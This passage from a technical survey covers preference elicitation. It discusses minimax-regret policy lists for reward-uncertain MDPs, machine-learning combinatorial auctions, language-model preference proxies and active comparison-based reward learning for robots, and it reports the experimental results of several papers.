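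### Using part of the list

A shorter list saves time but can make regret look too low. If the list contained only staying in the city, the program would recommend staying and report zero regret, although the person could lose 60. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which the best policy on the list can fall short of the true best policy under any feasible reward function. The program then underestimates the rival's value, and therefore max regret, by at most $\varepsilon$. If it reports 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the person can't lose more than 2.5. The LP relaxation gave no useful upper bound of this kind.

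Regan and Boutilier prove that the recommended policy's max regret is within $2\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The argument above gives a tighter bound of $\varepsilon$, because the reported figure is never higher than the true minimax regret.

Short lists worked well when πWitness first explored changes to the policies that had improved the list most. For 256 states and a reward dimension of 6, the first 500 policies brought the average error in minimax regret below 2%. Computing regret with them took under 0.4 seconds, fast enough to use between questions. Building the list took almost two hours, but the program does this once, before the session. However, πWitness doesn't compute $\varepsilon$. Regan and Boutilier measured the error by comparing the results with exact minimax regret, which isn't available when a problem is too large to solve exactly.

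Oh and Kim's approximate version follows random straight lines through the feasible set and collects the best policy in each region they cross. On MDPs with 64 states and an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, it reduced the error below 1% in 33 seconds, while πWitness hadn't done so after 20 minutes. (Oh and Kim describe these rewards as four-dimensional, so they probably count dimensions differently from Regan and Boutilier, who found about ten policies at dimension 4.) But the faster method collected 730 policies to get the error below 5%, compared with 72 for πWitness, and every extra policy adds an LP to later regret computations.

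### Changing the list between questions

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier introduced an algorithm that does compute $\varepsilon$. It divides the feasible set into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within a region, that policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. The true optimal value is the maximum of many linear functions, so the gap between the two values is convex and is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm solves the MDP at every corner, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest gap to the list, and redraws the regions. It can stop when the largest gap is small enough.

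If only staying is on the list, the region is the whole rectangle of possible values for $x$ and $y$. The largest gap is 60, at the corner where $x = 3$ and $y = 10$, so the program adds moving to the list. All the gaps are then zero, which proves the list is complete.

On MDPs with 128 states, 500 policies reduced $\varepsilon$ to less than 1% of its initial value. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the reward dimension rose from 6 to 8, probably because regions in more dimensions have many more corners.

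The person's answers also make some policies unnecessary. In the city and coast example, two answers showed that staying can't be worth more than moving, so the program can drop staying from the list. It can then add new policies that matter under the remaining reward functions without slowing down the regret computation. The program can make these changes while the person thinks about the next question.

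Regan and Boutilier tested this on a model of a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. At each step, the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The caregiver has to say how much finishing the task is worth compared with delays and intrusive prompts. The model had about 3,000 state-action pairs but only 12 reward dimensions. They limited the initial list to less than 5% of the nondominated policies so that computing regret took no more than a second, and they gave the program ten seconds after each question to update the list.

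| | Fixed list | List updated between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reduce the regret bound to 20% of its initial value | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stuck at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | Zero after about 60 questions |

These figures include $\varepsilon$, so they are upper bounds on regret. With the fixed list, more answers couldn't help, because the remaining uncertainty came from policies missing from the list rather than from the person's preferences. Updating the list made it possible to prove the final policy optimal after about five questions per unknown reward. This is a much stronger result than for the shared-server problem, where the program could report only a lower bound.

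### Uncertain transitions

All these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. If the probabilities are uncertain, a policy no longer has a fixed list of occupancy frequencies, so the small LPs don't work. Asking about preferences doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so regret may stay above zero however many questions the person answers.

*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) dealt with this by sampling. Each sample is a complete model with its own transition probabilities and rewards, such as one possible map of a disaster area. The program first computes the best achievable value for each model, then looks for a single policy that minimizes the largest shortfall from these values across the samples.

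This takes the rival out of the search but makes the recommended policy harder to find. Its value depends on products $\pi v$, where $\pi$ is the unknown probability of taking an action and $v$ is the unknown value of what follows. If the policy makes no random choices, $\pi$ is 0 or 1 and big-M constraints can represent the product exactly. Otherwise the program rewrites it as a difference of squares:

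$$\pi v = \left(\frac{v + \pi}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{v - \pi}{2}\right)^2$$

It then approximates each square by a chain of straight segments, which a MIP can handle. If the square rises by $h$ over each segment, the error in regret after $H$ time steps is at most

$$\frac{|A|\,h\,(1 - \gamma^{H-1})}{4(1 - \gamma)}$$

With four actions, five steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and $h = 0.1$, this is 0.34. Smaller segments reduce the error but make the MIP larger.

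The formula covers only the error from the segments. Sampling adds another error, because the worst model may not be in the sample. To reduce this risk, Ahmed and colleagues choose samples whose best policies differ as much as possible. On a 4×4 grid, 15 samples gave a regret within 10% of the regret over 250 test maps. This is good evidence that few samples are needed on such a small grid, but the 15 samples came from the 250 test maps, and the result doesn't bound the regret on other maps.

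The MIP scales poorly. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, compare it with a local search that changes the policy at one time step at a time. Earlier frequencies and later values then stay fixed, so the products disappear and each change requires only an LP. The search stops when no change at a single time step reduces regret, which doesn't guarantee the best policy. In the disaster-rescue problem, with 15 sampled maps and regret measured on 250, the results were:

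| States | MIP: time, regret | Local search: time, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 46 s, 1.85 | 1.6 s, 1.75 |
| 16 | 1,618 s, 1.96 | 5.2 s, 1.88 |
| 24 | one-hour limit, 1.87 | 16 s, 1.81 |
| 100 | one-hour limit, 1.43 | 328 s, 1.41 |

They also tried replacing regret with a simpler measure that adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls short of the best immediate reward in that state. When the uncertainty at each time step is independent, dynamic programming can minimise this measure quickly. But minimising it can miss rewards further ahead. In a row of three cells with a reward only in the last, staying in the first cell forever scores zero, the best possible score, because no action there earns an immediate reward.

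Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a finite list of fully known models. When only the rewards are uncertain, a finite list is easy because the master LP handles it. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", holds. They build one MDP per clause, in which each state is a variable and the action there sets it to true or false. A policy earns a reward as soon as one choice satisfies the clause, and nothing if none does. A single policy has zero regret in every MDP only if its choices satisfy every clause, so finding one would solve 3-SAT. Random choices don't help, because every set of choices the policy might make would have to satisfy all the clauses. The proof ignores discounting,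 but making later rewards larger would correct for that.

Their exact algorithm considers only policies without random choices. It divides them into groups by requiring or forbidding an action in some state, then solves each MDP separately under those restrictions. If even these separate solutions lose too much in one of the MDPs, no single policy in the group can do better there, and the algorithm discards the group. Within five minutes, the algorithm proved optimality on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for the 2013 MIP. The number of states did not predict difficulty well. A maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 models took nine seconds, but a 64-state grid with five possible layouts had a 20% gap between the best policy found and the lower bound when time ran out.

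It may also be unnecessary to settle on a single policy. Someone who can identify the true model shortly before acting, such as a rescue team that surveys the area first, can prepare several policies in advance. Lutz and colleagues found that preparing two policies instead of one eliminated regret in two of their benchmarks and reduced it substantially in the others.

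## Combinatorial auctions and the value of packages

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on packages of goods as well as on single goods. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum to phone companies, because a licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. The usual aim is efficiency, meaning the allocation with the highest total value to the bidders. With $m$ different goods there are $2^m$ packages, so with 18 licences each bidder has 262,144 packages to value. The auctioneer also has to combine answers from several bidders, who may gain by lying.

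### How much bidders may have to reveal

Nisan and Segal proved in 2006 that if values can follow any pattern, a procedure that always finds an efficient allocation needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods. For example, suppose two bidders each value any package with more than half the goods at 1 and any package with less than half at 0, while a package with exactly half may be worth either 0 or 1. The auctioneer should look for an even split that gives both bidders a package worth 1. With 18 goods there are 48,620 even splits, perhaps only one of them works, and the values of the other packages don't help identify it. Under any protocol, the bidders must in the worst case send at least one bit for every half-sized package, which comes to 138 billion bits for 40 goods.

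Accepting a less efficient allocation doesn't help much either. With $n$ bidders, selling everything to the bidder who values the whole lot most achieves at least $1/n$ of the highest possible total value, because nobody's share in the best allocation is worth more to them than the whole lot. When there are a few bidders and many goods, guaranteeing any larger fraction also takes exponential communication.

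Some restrictions on values avoid the problem. As with product features, additive values need only 18 numbers for 18 goods, or 171 if goods also interact in pairs. A bidder who wants only a few particular packages can list them. The best-known restriction is gross substitutes, under which raising the price of one good never makes a bidder give up another. The auctioneer can then find an efficient allocation with a polynomial number of questions by adjusting the price of each good. Nisan and Segal also showed that assuming only that extra goods add less and less value isn't enough. Neighbouring licences violate gross substitutes, since a company that can't afford one may no longer want the other.

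### Value queries and demand queries

A value query asks what a package is worth to the bidder. A demand query gives a price for each good and asks which package the bidder would buy. If the bidder picks $x$ at prices $p$, then for every other package $x'$,

$$v(x) - p \cdot x \;\ge\; v(x') - p \cdot x'$$

One demand answer therefore gives information about all $2^m$ packages, but only about their relative values, whereas a value answer gives the exact value of one package.

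*Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type has a weakness that the other can repair. In a variant of the paper's example, ten identical licences are for sale. A local firm would pay 100 for one licence and has no use for more. A national firm values all ten at 94 and nine at 84. The best allocation gives one licence to the local firm and nine to the national firm, for a total of 184.

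Demand queries never lead to this allocation. At any price below 9.4 per licence, the national firm makes more profit on ten licences than on nine, and above 9.4 it buys none. The auctioneer counts only packages that a bidder has asked for or valued, so the highest total value it can reach is 100, or 54% of the optimum. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions, even infinitely many demand queries can't raise efficiency noticeably above 50%. In this example, a single value query about nine licences raises efficiency to 100%.

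Value queries work badly at the start, when the program has no information about which packages matter. Earlier designs began by asking about random packages, and a phone company can't easily put a price on a random set of licences. In simulations, asking about 100 random packages and choosing the best allocation from the answers lost 29% to 49% of the possible value.

Demand queries can also prove that an allocation is efficient. Suppose that at some set of prices, the packages bidders ask for exactly use up the goods. Each bidder then has their most profitable package, and no other allocation can bring in more revenue at those prices, so the total value is as high as possible. But such prices may not exist. In the example, bidders demand at least 11 licences at any price below 9.4 and only one at any price above it.

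### A neural network inside a MIP

To choose good questions, the program has to predict values for packages that it hasn't asked about. The auction design of Soumalias and colleagues, called MLHCA, trains a small neural network for each bidder. The network takes the number of each good in a package and passes it through one to three layers of at most 30 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which we can call $a$, and outputs

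$$z = \min\{t,\; \max\{0, a\}\}$$

where $t$ is a cap. For example, a unit with $a = 4A + 4B - 3$ and a cap of 5 outputs 0 for neither good, 1 for either good alone and 5 for both, so it represents two goods that are worth more together.

Because each unit is piecewise linear, a MIP can search for the allocation with the highest total predicted value. It gives the unit a 0-1 variable $y$ and requires $z \ge 0$ and

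$$z \le t\,y, \qquad z \le a + L\,(1-y)$$

where $-L$ is the lowest value that $a$ can take. If $y = 1$, the output can be as high as $a$ or the cap, whichever is lower. If $y = 0$, the output is 0. The solver is maximising, so it picks whichever gives more.

These upper limits are enough only if a higher output never lowers the predicted value. In an ordinary network, a later layer may subtract $z$, and the solver could then inflate the predicted value by setting $z$ too low. Preventing this requires lower limits as well, and a second 0-1 variable for the cap. MLHCA's networks have no negative weights, which allows the smaller encoding and makes the predictions monotone, so adding a good to a package never reduces its predicted value.

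Monotonicity also improves predictions, because a bidder's value for one package is then a minimum for every package that contains it. Soumalias and colleagues compare two earlier designs that each used 100 value queries. In a simulated auction where neighbouring licences are worth more together, the design with monotone networks lost 0.7% of the possible value and the one with ordinary networks lost 2.9%. In a much larger simulation, they lost 8.2% and 9.1% respectively.

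The MIP is slow for the same reason as the big-M programs for policies. In the relaxation, $y$ can be a fraction. With only good $A$ in the package, the unit above should output 1, but with $L = 3$ the relaxation sets $y$ to 0.5 and gets 2.5. As in those programs, a larger constant makes the error worse. In a deeper network, the limits for each layer depend on the limits for the layer before, so these errors can build up. The solver then has to try many combinations of 0-1 values to rule out allocations that look good only in the relaxation. The largest test had ten bidders with 30 to 60 units each, so even the smaller encoding has 300 to 600 binary variables, plus those for the goods.

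### The auction round by round

MLHCA asks each bidder 40 demand queries and then 60 value queries:

1. For 20 rounds, the program posts prices and raises them for goods that too many bidders want, as in the clock auctions that governments already use.
2. For the next 20 rounds, it trains the networks on all the answers so far and uses them to choose the next prices. If demand exactly matches supply, the auction ends.
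3. It asks each bidder the value of the package they would win if the auction stopped now.
4. For the remaining 59 rounds, it finds the best allocation under the networks and asks each bidder the value of their package in it, excluding packages already covered by that bidder's value answers. It retrains every fourth round.
5. It chooses the final allocation from the bidders' answers alone, so a wrong prediction can waste a question but can't itself count as a bid.

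In the licence example, the national firm's demand answers show that it will pay up to about 9.4 each for ten licences. Soumalias and colleagues prove that a network trained on such answers, with a penalty on large weights, will predict values along a straight line, so it predicts a value of about 84.6 for nine licences. The allocation with the highest total predicted value is now one licence for the local firm and nine for the national firm, so the next query to the national firm is about nine licences.

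Demand queries greatly increase the computation needed for training. To learn from an answer, the program has to solve an optimisation problem to find which package the network predicts would be most profitable at the same prices. If that package differs from the bidder's choice, training reduces the difference in predicted profit between the two. The program solves millions of these problems per auction, each in under 0.2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds each, a million would take 2.3 days.

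Choosing the next prices is easier, because the program can treat the bidders separately. If $c_j$ is the number of copies of good $j$ and $M_i$ is bidder $i$'s network, it minimises

$$W(p) = \sum_j c_j\,p_j + \sum_i \max_x \big[M_i(x) - p \cdot x\big]$$

This function is convex, and its slope for each good is supply minus predicted demand. Each step therefore raises the price of goods in excess demand and lowers the others. A value round needs at least one joint MIP over all the bidders' networks, and may need several because each bidder has a different list of excluded packages. With ten bidders, there can be as many as 37 joint MIPs for every four rounds.

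The question in step 3, called the bridge bid, prevents a loss when the query type changes. Suppose a bidder asked for a package at a price of 10 but values it at 50. The program has recorded only that the package is worth at least 10. If a value query then reveals another allocation worth 30, the program will switch to it and lose 20 in value. Without the bridge bid, efficiency in the largest simulation fell by 7.3 percentage points at the first value query and took 20 more queries to recover.

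### Efficiency, revenue and computing time

Soumalias and colleagues tested MLHCA on 50 simulated auctions in each of four domains. The largest domain imitates Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, with 42 kinds of licence, two or three copies of each and more than $10^{20}$ possible packages. The table compares MLHCA's average losses with those of three other designs after 100 queries per bidder. BOCA uses only value queries, ML-CCA uses only demand queries with learned prices, and the clock auction raises prices by a fixed percentage.

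| Domain | Goods, bidders | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction | MLHCA computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 18, 7 | 0.00% | – | 1.77% | 9.60% | 37 hours |
| Local synergy | 18, 6 | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% | 17 hours |
| Single region | 3 kinds, 7 | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% | 11 hours |
| Multi-region | 42 kinds, 10 | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% | 7 days |

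MLHCA overtook BOCA's final result within 58 queries in all three domains where the two could be compared. Its gain over the clock auction in the multi-region domain is 2.7 percentage points. The real Canadian auction raised 5.27 billion US dollars, so each percentage point there would be worth at least 50 million. Running one 20- or 24-core computer for a week costs far less, although the clock auction needs only simple arithmetic to set its prices.

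The order of the queries matters: a version that asked 80 value queries and then 20 demand queries lost 5.1% in the local-synergy domain, compared with 0.04% for the original order. Mixing the two types in training helps less consistently. For a national bidder in the multi-region domain, a network trained on both types had an average error of 4% of a typical package's value, measured on packages that the bidder would buy at some prices. With the same number of queries, the error was 13% when all were demand queries and 24% when all were value queries. But in the local-synergy domain, demand queries alone gave the smallest error on such packages.

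Higher efficiency also didn't always mean more revenue. In the multi-region domain, MLHCA collected payments equal to 28% of the highest possible total value, while BOCA collected 42%. Answers to demand queries there established only low minimum values, which did little to raise winners' payments.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the method would work in a real auction. The researchers tuned the networks separately for each type of bidder, using other simulated bidders of the same type. A government running an auction for phone companies couldn't tune the networks on hundreds of other companies drawn from the same distribution as the real bidders.

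### Learning a pricing rule before the auction

MLHCA takes seven days to compute 100 rounds, an average of 1.7 hours per round. Soumalias and colleagues consider this acceptable because real auctions rarely hold more than two rounds a day. However, the 2014 Canadian auction held 108 rounds in 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026). At nearly five rounds a day, MLHCA would need about eight hours of computing daily.

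Paul Tosta and colleagues move the computation to before the auction. Their system, FastCombo, learns a pricing rule by reinforcement learning on millions of simulated rounds. During the auction, it computes the next prices from the answers so far in one pass through a neural network, without running an optimisation.

Training over whole auctions can also teach a pricing rule to choose prices for the information they reveal. Suppose two bidders want one item, and their values are (2, 1), (4, 3) or (6, 5), with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values. An auctioneer who always picks the price most likely to clear tries 5 first. If that fails, nobody has bid, so the auctioneer still can't tell which of the two lower pairs is correct. This approach takes 1.85 rounds on average. FastCombo learned to start at about 3.5. If neither bidder wants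 the item at that price, the values are (2, 1), and if both do, they are (6, 5), so the second price always clears and the average falls to 1.65 rounds. In a similar example with 1,000 possible pairs, always picking the price most likely to clear takes 334 rounds on average, while halving the possibilities each round takes at most 10.

On a standard set of simulated auctions with ten bidders and 12 items, the advantage in rounds mostly disappeared. The comparison is with a Bayesian method that maintains a posterior over values and optimises each price vector. Rounds are averages over auctions that all the tested methods cleared:

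| Domain | Cleared: FastCombo | Cleared: Bayesian | Rounds: FastCombo | Rounds: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% | 71.3% | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Paths | 95.1% | 95.5% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Regions | 94.2% | 95.5% | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% | 98.4% | 4.6 | 4.9 |

FastCombo therefore chooses prices faster, but fewer of its auctions succeed and it usually needs some extra rounds. It took at most 35 milliseconds per auction to choose prices, while the Bayesian method took roughly 300 to 900 times as long. This saves at most about half a minute per auction, which is not worthwhile if each extra round takes a phone company hours of work. It could be worthwhile for software that bids in many small auctions a day. Training and evaluation for the four domains used about 3,800 CPU-hours.

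The problem is also much easier than MLHCA's. Each bidder wants one package, and the program is told which one, so it faces only ten unknown values in total, instead of $2^{12}$ per bidder. Learned pricing rules have not been tested on a large spectrum auction.

### Language models as proxies

Another way to ask fewer questions is to let bidders describe what they want in ordinary language. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a language model between each bidder and the auctioneer. The proxy keeps a list of packages with values, and treats any other package as worth the same as the most valuable listed package it contains. The auctioneer uses integer programming to find prices and an allocation that would satisfy everyone if the lists were correct. If a bidder is dissatisfied, the proxy extends that bidder's list and the auctioneer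 tries again.

A conventional proxy learns the list with structured questions. It asks which package the bidder would prefer, then removes goods one at a time to see which ones matter. With $k$ relevant packages and $n$ goods, this takes at most $k$ demand queries and $kn$ value queries. For ten packages and 18 goods, that is at most 190 questions.

The language-model proxy starts with an open question, such as how the person plans to use the goods. It then estimates a value for each package from the conversation and a description of the auction. It multiplies these estimates by 0.75, because an overestimate could make the person pay too much or keep a package from someone who values it more.

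The conventional proxy needed ten interactions per person to reach 75% efficiency. A language model that chose value and demand queries but didn't estimate missing values also needed about ten. Adding the estimates reduced this to four, and adding the open question reduced it to two. Most of the saving came from guessing values the person never stated. To reach full efficiency, a hybrid version switches to the conventional method after ten steps and gradually reduces the remaining guesses to zero. The hybrid needed about ten more interactions than the conventional proxy to learn a person's values exactly.

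The auctions had only six goods, and the proxy makes a separate estimate for each of the 64 packages. With 18 goods it would need 262,144 estimates per bidder, so this version reduces the number of questions but doesn't solve the computational problem. The same language model also simulated the 27 bidders and served as their proxy. The proxy may have guessed their values well partly because the model produces similar values for a pair of headphones in both roles. A second model gave similar values for the same bidders, but that only tests whether the descriptions were clear. It doesn't test whether a proxy could estimate a real person's values.

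*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model proxy with a neural network, which avoids estimating every package separately. The paper studies course allocation, where students want sets of courses and pay no money. Each student first rates courses on a form, then writes one paragraph about their preferences. The language model uses the paragraph to answer about 300 comparisons between course schedules, and these answers train the student's network. Schedules chosen with the trained network were worth 19.3% more to the simulated students than those based on the form alone. An earlier system gained 14.2% by asking each student to make 20 comparisons directly.

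The proxy was right in only about 72% of comparisons, up from 60% before it was made to list the relevant preferences before answering. It made mistakes when an answer depended on numerical trade-offs, and it sometimes invented details when the description was long. A training loss designed for noisy labels also helped; with the standard loss, the gain was only 8.3%.

The researchers then replaced the proxy's answers with correct ones and added errors at random:

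| Accuracy of answers | Change in value of the student's schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

In theory, any accuracy above 50% makes the student's true preferences a best fit to the noisy answers. But with a few hundred answers, 55% accuracy made the schedules worse. The real proxy, at 72% accuracy, also improved schedules less than answers with random errors did at 70%. This suggests that the proxy's mistakes follow a pattern, which more answers from the same proxy wouldn't correct. Although schedules improved on average, 26% of the students got a worse one than they would have from the form alone. A language model wrote all the students' paragraphs from their known preferences. Every course had unlimited seats, so the experiment tested preference learning more than allocation.

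### Strategic answers

Most simulated bidders in these auction tests tell the truth, but real bidders have reasons not to, because their answers affect what they win and what everyone pays. A common payment rule, VCG, charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the total value to the others. In the licence example, the national firm would get all ten licences, worth 94, if the local firm stayed away. When the local firm takes part, the national firm gets nine, worth 84, so the local firm pays 10. The national firm pays nothing, because the local firm gets its one licence either way.

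If bidders report all their values at once, truthful reporting is the best strategy under this rule. But the national firm can still hurt its rival at no cost. By claiming that ten licences are worth 99, it raises the local firm's payment to 15 without changing the allocation. Spectrum auctions therefore have activity rules that compare new bids with earlier choices. If the national firm bought nothing at a price of 9.5, it can't later claim that ten licences are worth more than 95. To claim 99, it would have had to keep asking for ten licences at higher prices and risk paying more than they are worth to it.

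An auction that learns as it goes gives bidders another opportunity to manipulate it, since each answer affects the later questions that everyone receives. To limit this, in three of every four value rounds after the bridge bid, MLHCA leaves out one bidder and asks about the best allocation for the rest. The answers help determine the absent bidder's payment, which should then depend little on what that bidder says.

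Soumalias and colleagues show that in the value-query phase, answering truthfully is each bidder's best response to truthful rivals under two assumptions. A bidder's answers must not affect the total value the others could achieve without that bidder, and the auction must find the efficient allocation when everybody is truthful. The second assumption is plausible in the three smaller domains but fails in the multi-region domain, the one most like a real spectrum auction, where truthful bidders still lost 4.8% on average.

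MLHCA can detect answers that no monotone value function could explain, because the network can't fit them all. But this check may not distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and it misses consistent lies, which the network can fit perfectly. With language-model proxies, bidders could also give misleading descriptions of their preferences. Huang and colleagues assume that people describe their preferences truthfully, and suggest that free-form conversation might discourage manipulation because it is hard to work out which false description would be profitable. Simulations could test some of this if the simulated bidders learned to pursue their own profit. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to study bidders' strategies in other combinatorial auctions, and Soumalias and colleagues propose doing the same for MLHCA.

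## Comparing robot trajectories

Someone teaching their own robot has less reason to mislead it than a bidder has to mislead an auctioneer. The difficulty is the number of ways the robot could move. In one task, a simulated Fetch robot reaches for an object using seven controls over 19 time steps. Even if each control had only ten settings, there would be $10^{133}$ ways to move. Real controls vary continuously, so a program can't give every state its own reward or list the nondominated policies.

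Active preference-based reward learning avoids such lists by asking about trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions. The person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, and the program uses the answers to choose the next pair. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed a version for simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They point out that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to say how much reward it deserves.

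### Sampling the weights

The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is again a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. In the driving simulator, the features are the car's distance from the nearest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The program therefore has to learn only four weights, however many positions the cars can take. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks trajectory $A$ over $B$ depends only on $w \cdot \psi$, where $\psi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ is the difference in their features.

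The program approximates the posterior over $w$ with a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current weights. It accepts the change if the new weights are more probable given the answers so far. If they are half as probable, it accepts the change half the time. Over many steps, the share of time the walk spends in each region of weights roughly matches that region's posterior probability. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used 1,000 weight vectors sampled this way.

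### Why comparisons don't require planning

For each proposed $w$, the program calculates how probable the person's answers would be. Both trajectories in a comparison already exist, so their features are fixed and each answer takes one multiplication of $w$ by $\psi$.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also keeps a posterior over rewards, but it learns from a person's demonstrated behaviour. Suppose a driver brakes behind a slow car. Whether this indicates caution depends on what else the driver could have done and where that would have led. To calculate the probability of braking under a candidate reward, the program usually needs the long-term value of every available action, which means solving an MDP for that reward. Sampling the posterior with a random walk of 1,000 steps may then require solving 1,000 MDPs. Starting each solution from the previous one helps, because the reward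 weights change only slightly between steps, but in a continuous space even one solution can be slow.

Demonstrations can still be a useful starting point. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines them with comparisons because good demonstrations are hard to get and each comparison gives little information.

Learning from comparisons avoids planning only if people judge a trajectory by the rewards within it. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues found in their grid-world driving task, the probability of an answer depends on how good the starting and final states are, so the program would have to plan for each candidate reward here too. In either case, the robot has to find a good trajectory once it has learned the weights.

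### Which pair to show

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a person with the sampled weights $w_i$ would pick $A$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over the sample. When the person picks $A$, the program multiplies the probability of each $w_i$ by $p_i$. The total falls from 1 to $\bar p$, and the difference is the "volume" removed. If the person picks $B$, the volume removed is $\bar p$. The volume removal rule chooses the pair that removes the most in the less favourable case:

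$$\max_{A,B} \; \min\{\bar p,\; 1 - \bar p\}$$

With noiseless answers, this amounts to cutting the set of remaining weights in half, much like the method in the transplant study. With noisy answers, it has a flaw, because a pair of identical trajectories reaches the maximum score of 0.5. Everyone picks either one with equal probability, so the answer halves the probability of every $w_i$, and rescaling returns the posterior to what it was before.

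Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that identical trajectories are an optimal question under volume removal. They argue that the rule had worked in earlier studies only because the optimiser tended to stop at some other, locally best pair. They propose choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

$$\max_{A,B} \; \Big[ H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i) \Big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

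The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the person's weights, which is high when the two trajectories are hard to tell apart. For example, with four sampled weight vectors:

| Pair | Probability of picking A under each vector | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
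| Clear choice, even split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clear choice, uneven split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 bits |

Volume removal ranks the pair of identical trajectories equal to the best question and above the third pair, which is nearly as informative as the best. It also overrates near-identical pairs. If a robot might need to move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal can lead it to ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1.

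Bıyık and Palan's team tested both rules on 15 people in driving and ball-tossing simulators and on 12 people with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulators, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

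The same study's stopping rule can assign each question a penalty, measured in bits, and end the questioning when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. This sensibly limits the person's effort but, unlike minimax regret, doesn't bound the regret of the robot's behaviour.

### The cost of one question

To score one pair, the program evaluates $w \cdot \psi$ for each of $M$ sampled weight vectors, so scoring $N$ candidate pairs takes $M \times N$ evaluations. With 1,000 vectors and 500,000 pairs, that is 500 million evaluations per question. Information gain and volume removal require the same order of computation. Trajectory length doesn't affect the number of evaluations, because the program calculates the features of every pair once, before the session.

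Sadigh and Dragan's team had no such pool and optimised the two trajectories directly. For the Fetch task above, this means searching over 266 control values for each pair, plus the starting state. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, found this search too slow to use on Fetch.

A fixed pool makes the search manageable, but it limits the questions to trajectories in the pool. Random driving may rarely bring two cars close together, for instance, so a pool of random trajectories could provide few useful questions about near misses. The trajectories don't have to be good, as long as they cover the range of each feature.

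Direct optimisation also fails to find the best question in some tasks, because it can get stuck at a pair that is only locally best. In two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, the program learned less from its questions than from questions from a pool.

Bıyık and Palan's team give a guarantee for choosing questions from a finite pool by information gain. Ignoring sampling error, asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains should yield at least 95% as much information as that sequence. But the proof uses a theorem about sets of questions chosen in advance, so it may not cover a program that adapts to each answer. The guarantee also compares the chosen questions only with others from the same pool.

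### Ten questions at a time

Asking one question at a time is slow because the system must wait for each answer and update the posterior before choosing the next question. Participants in Palan and Landolfi's study complained about the speed. Batch selection reduces the wait by choosing several questions, usually ten, using the same posterior.

The ten highest-scoring pairs would make a poor batch, because many of them would be near-duplicates. Finding the best combination is impractical, since there are about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten pairs from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık and Sadigh's most successful shortcut, successive elimination, repeatedly takes the two most similar pairs on the shortlist and drops the less informative one, until ten remain. The 2024 study introduced a method based on a probability distribution that favours sets of informative but dissimilar pairs. This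 method beat successive elimination in four of five simulated tasks.

The 2024 study also measured the average time to generate a question:

| Simulated task | One at a time, optimised directly | Batches of ten, from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36 s | about 3 s |
| Tossing an object | 46 s | about 3 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 69 s | about 3 s |
| Swimming | 146 s | about 3 s |
| Reaching with Fetch | too slow to run | under 4 s |

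The faster method also uses a pool, so not all of this gain comes from batching. The person still waits about 30 seconds before each batch, but can then answer ten questions without a pause. Several people with the same preferences could also share a batch.

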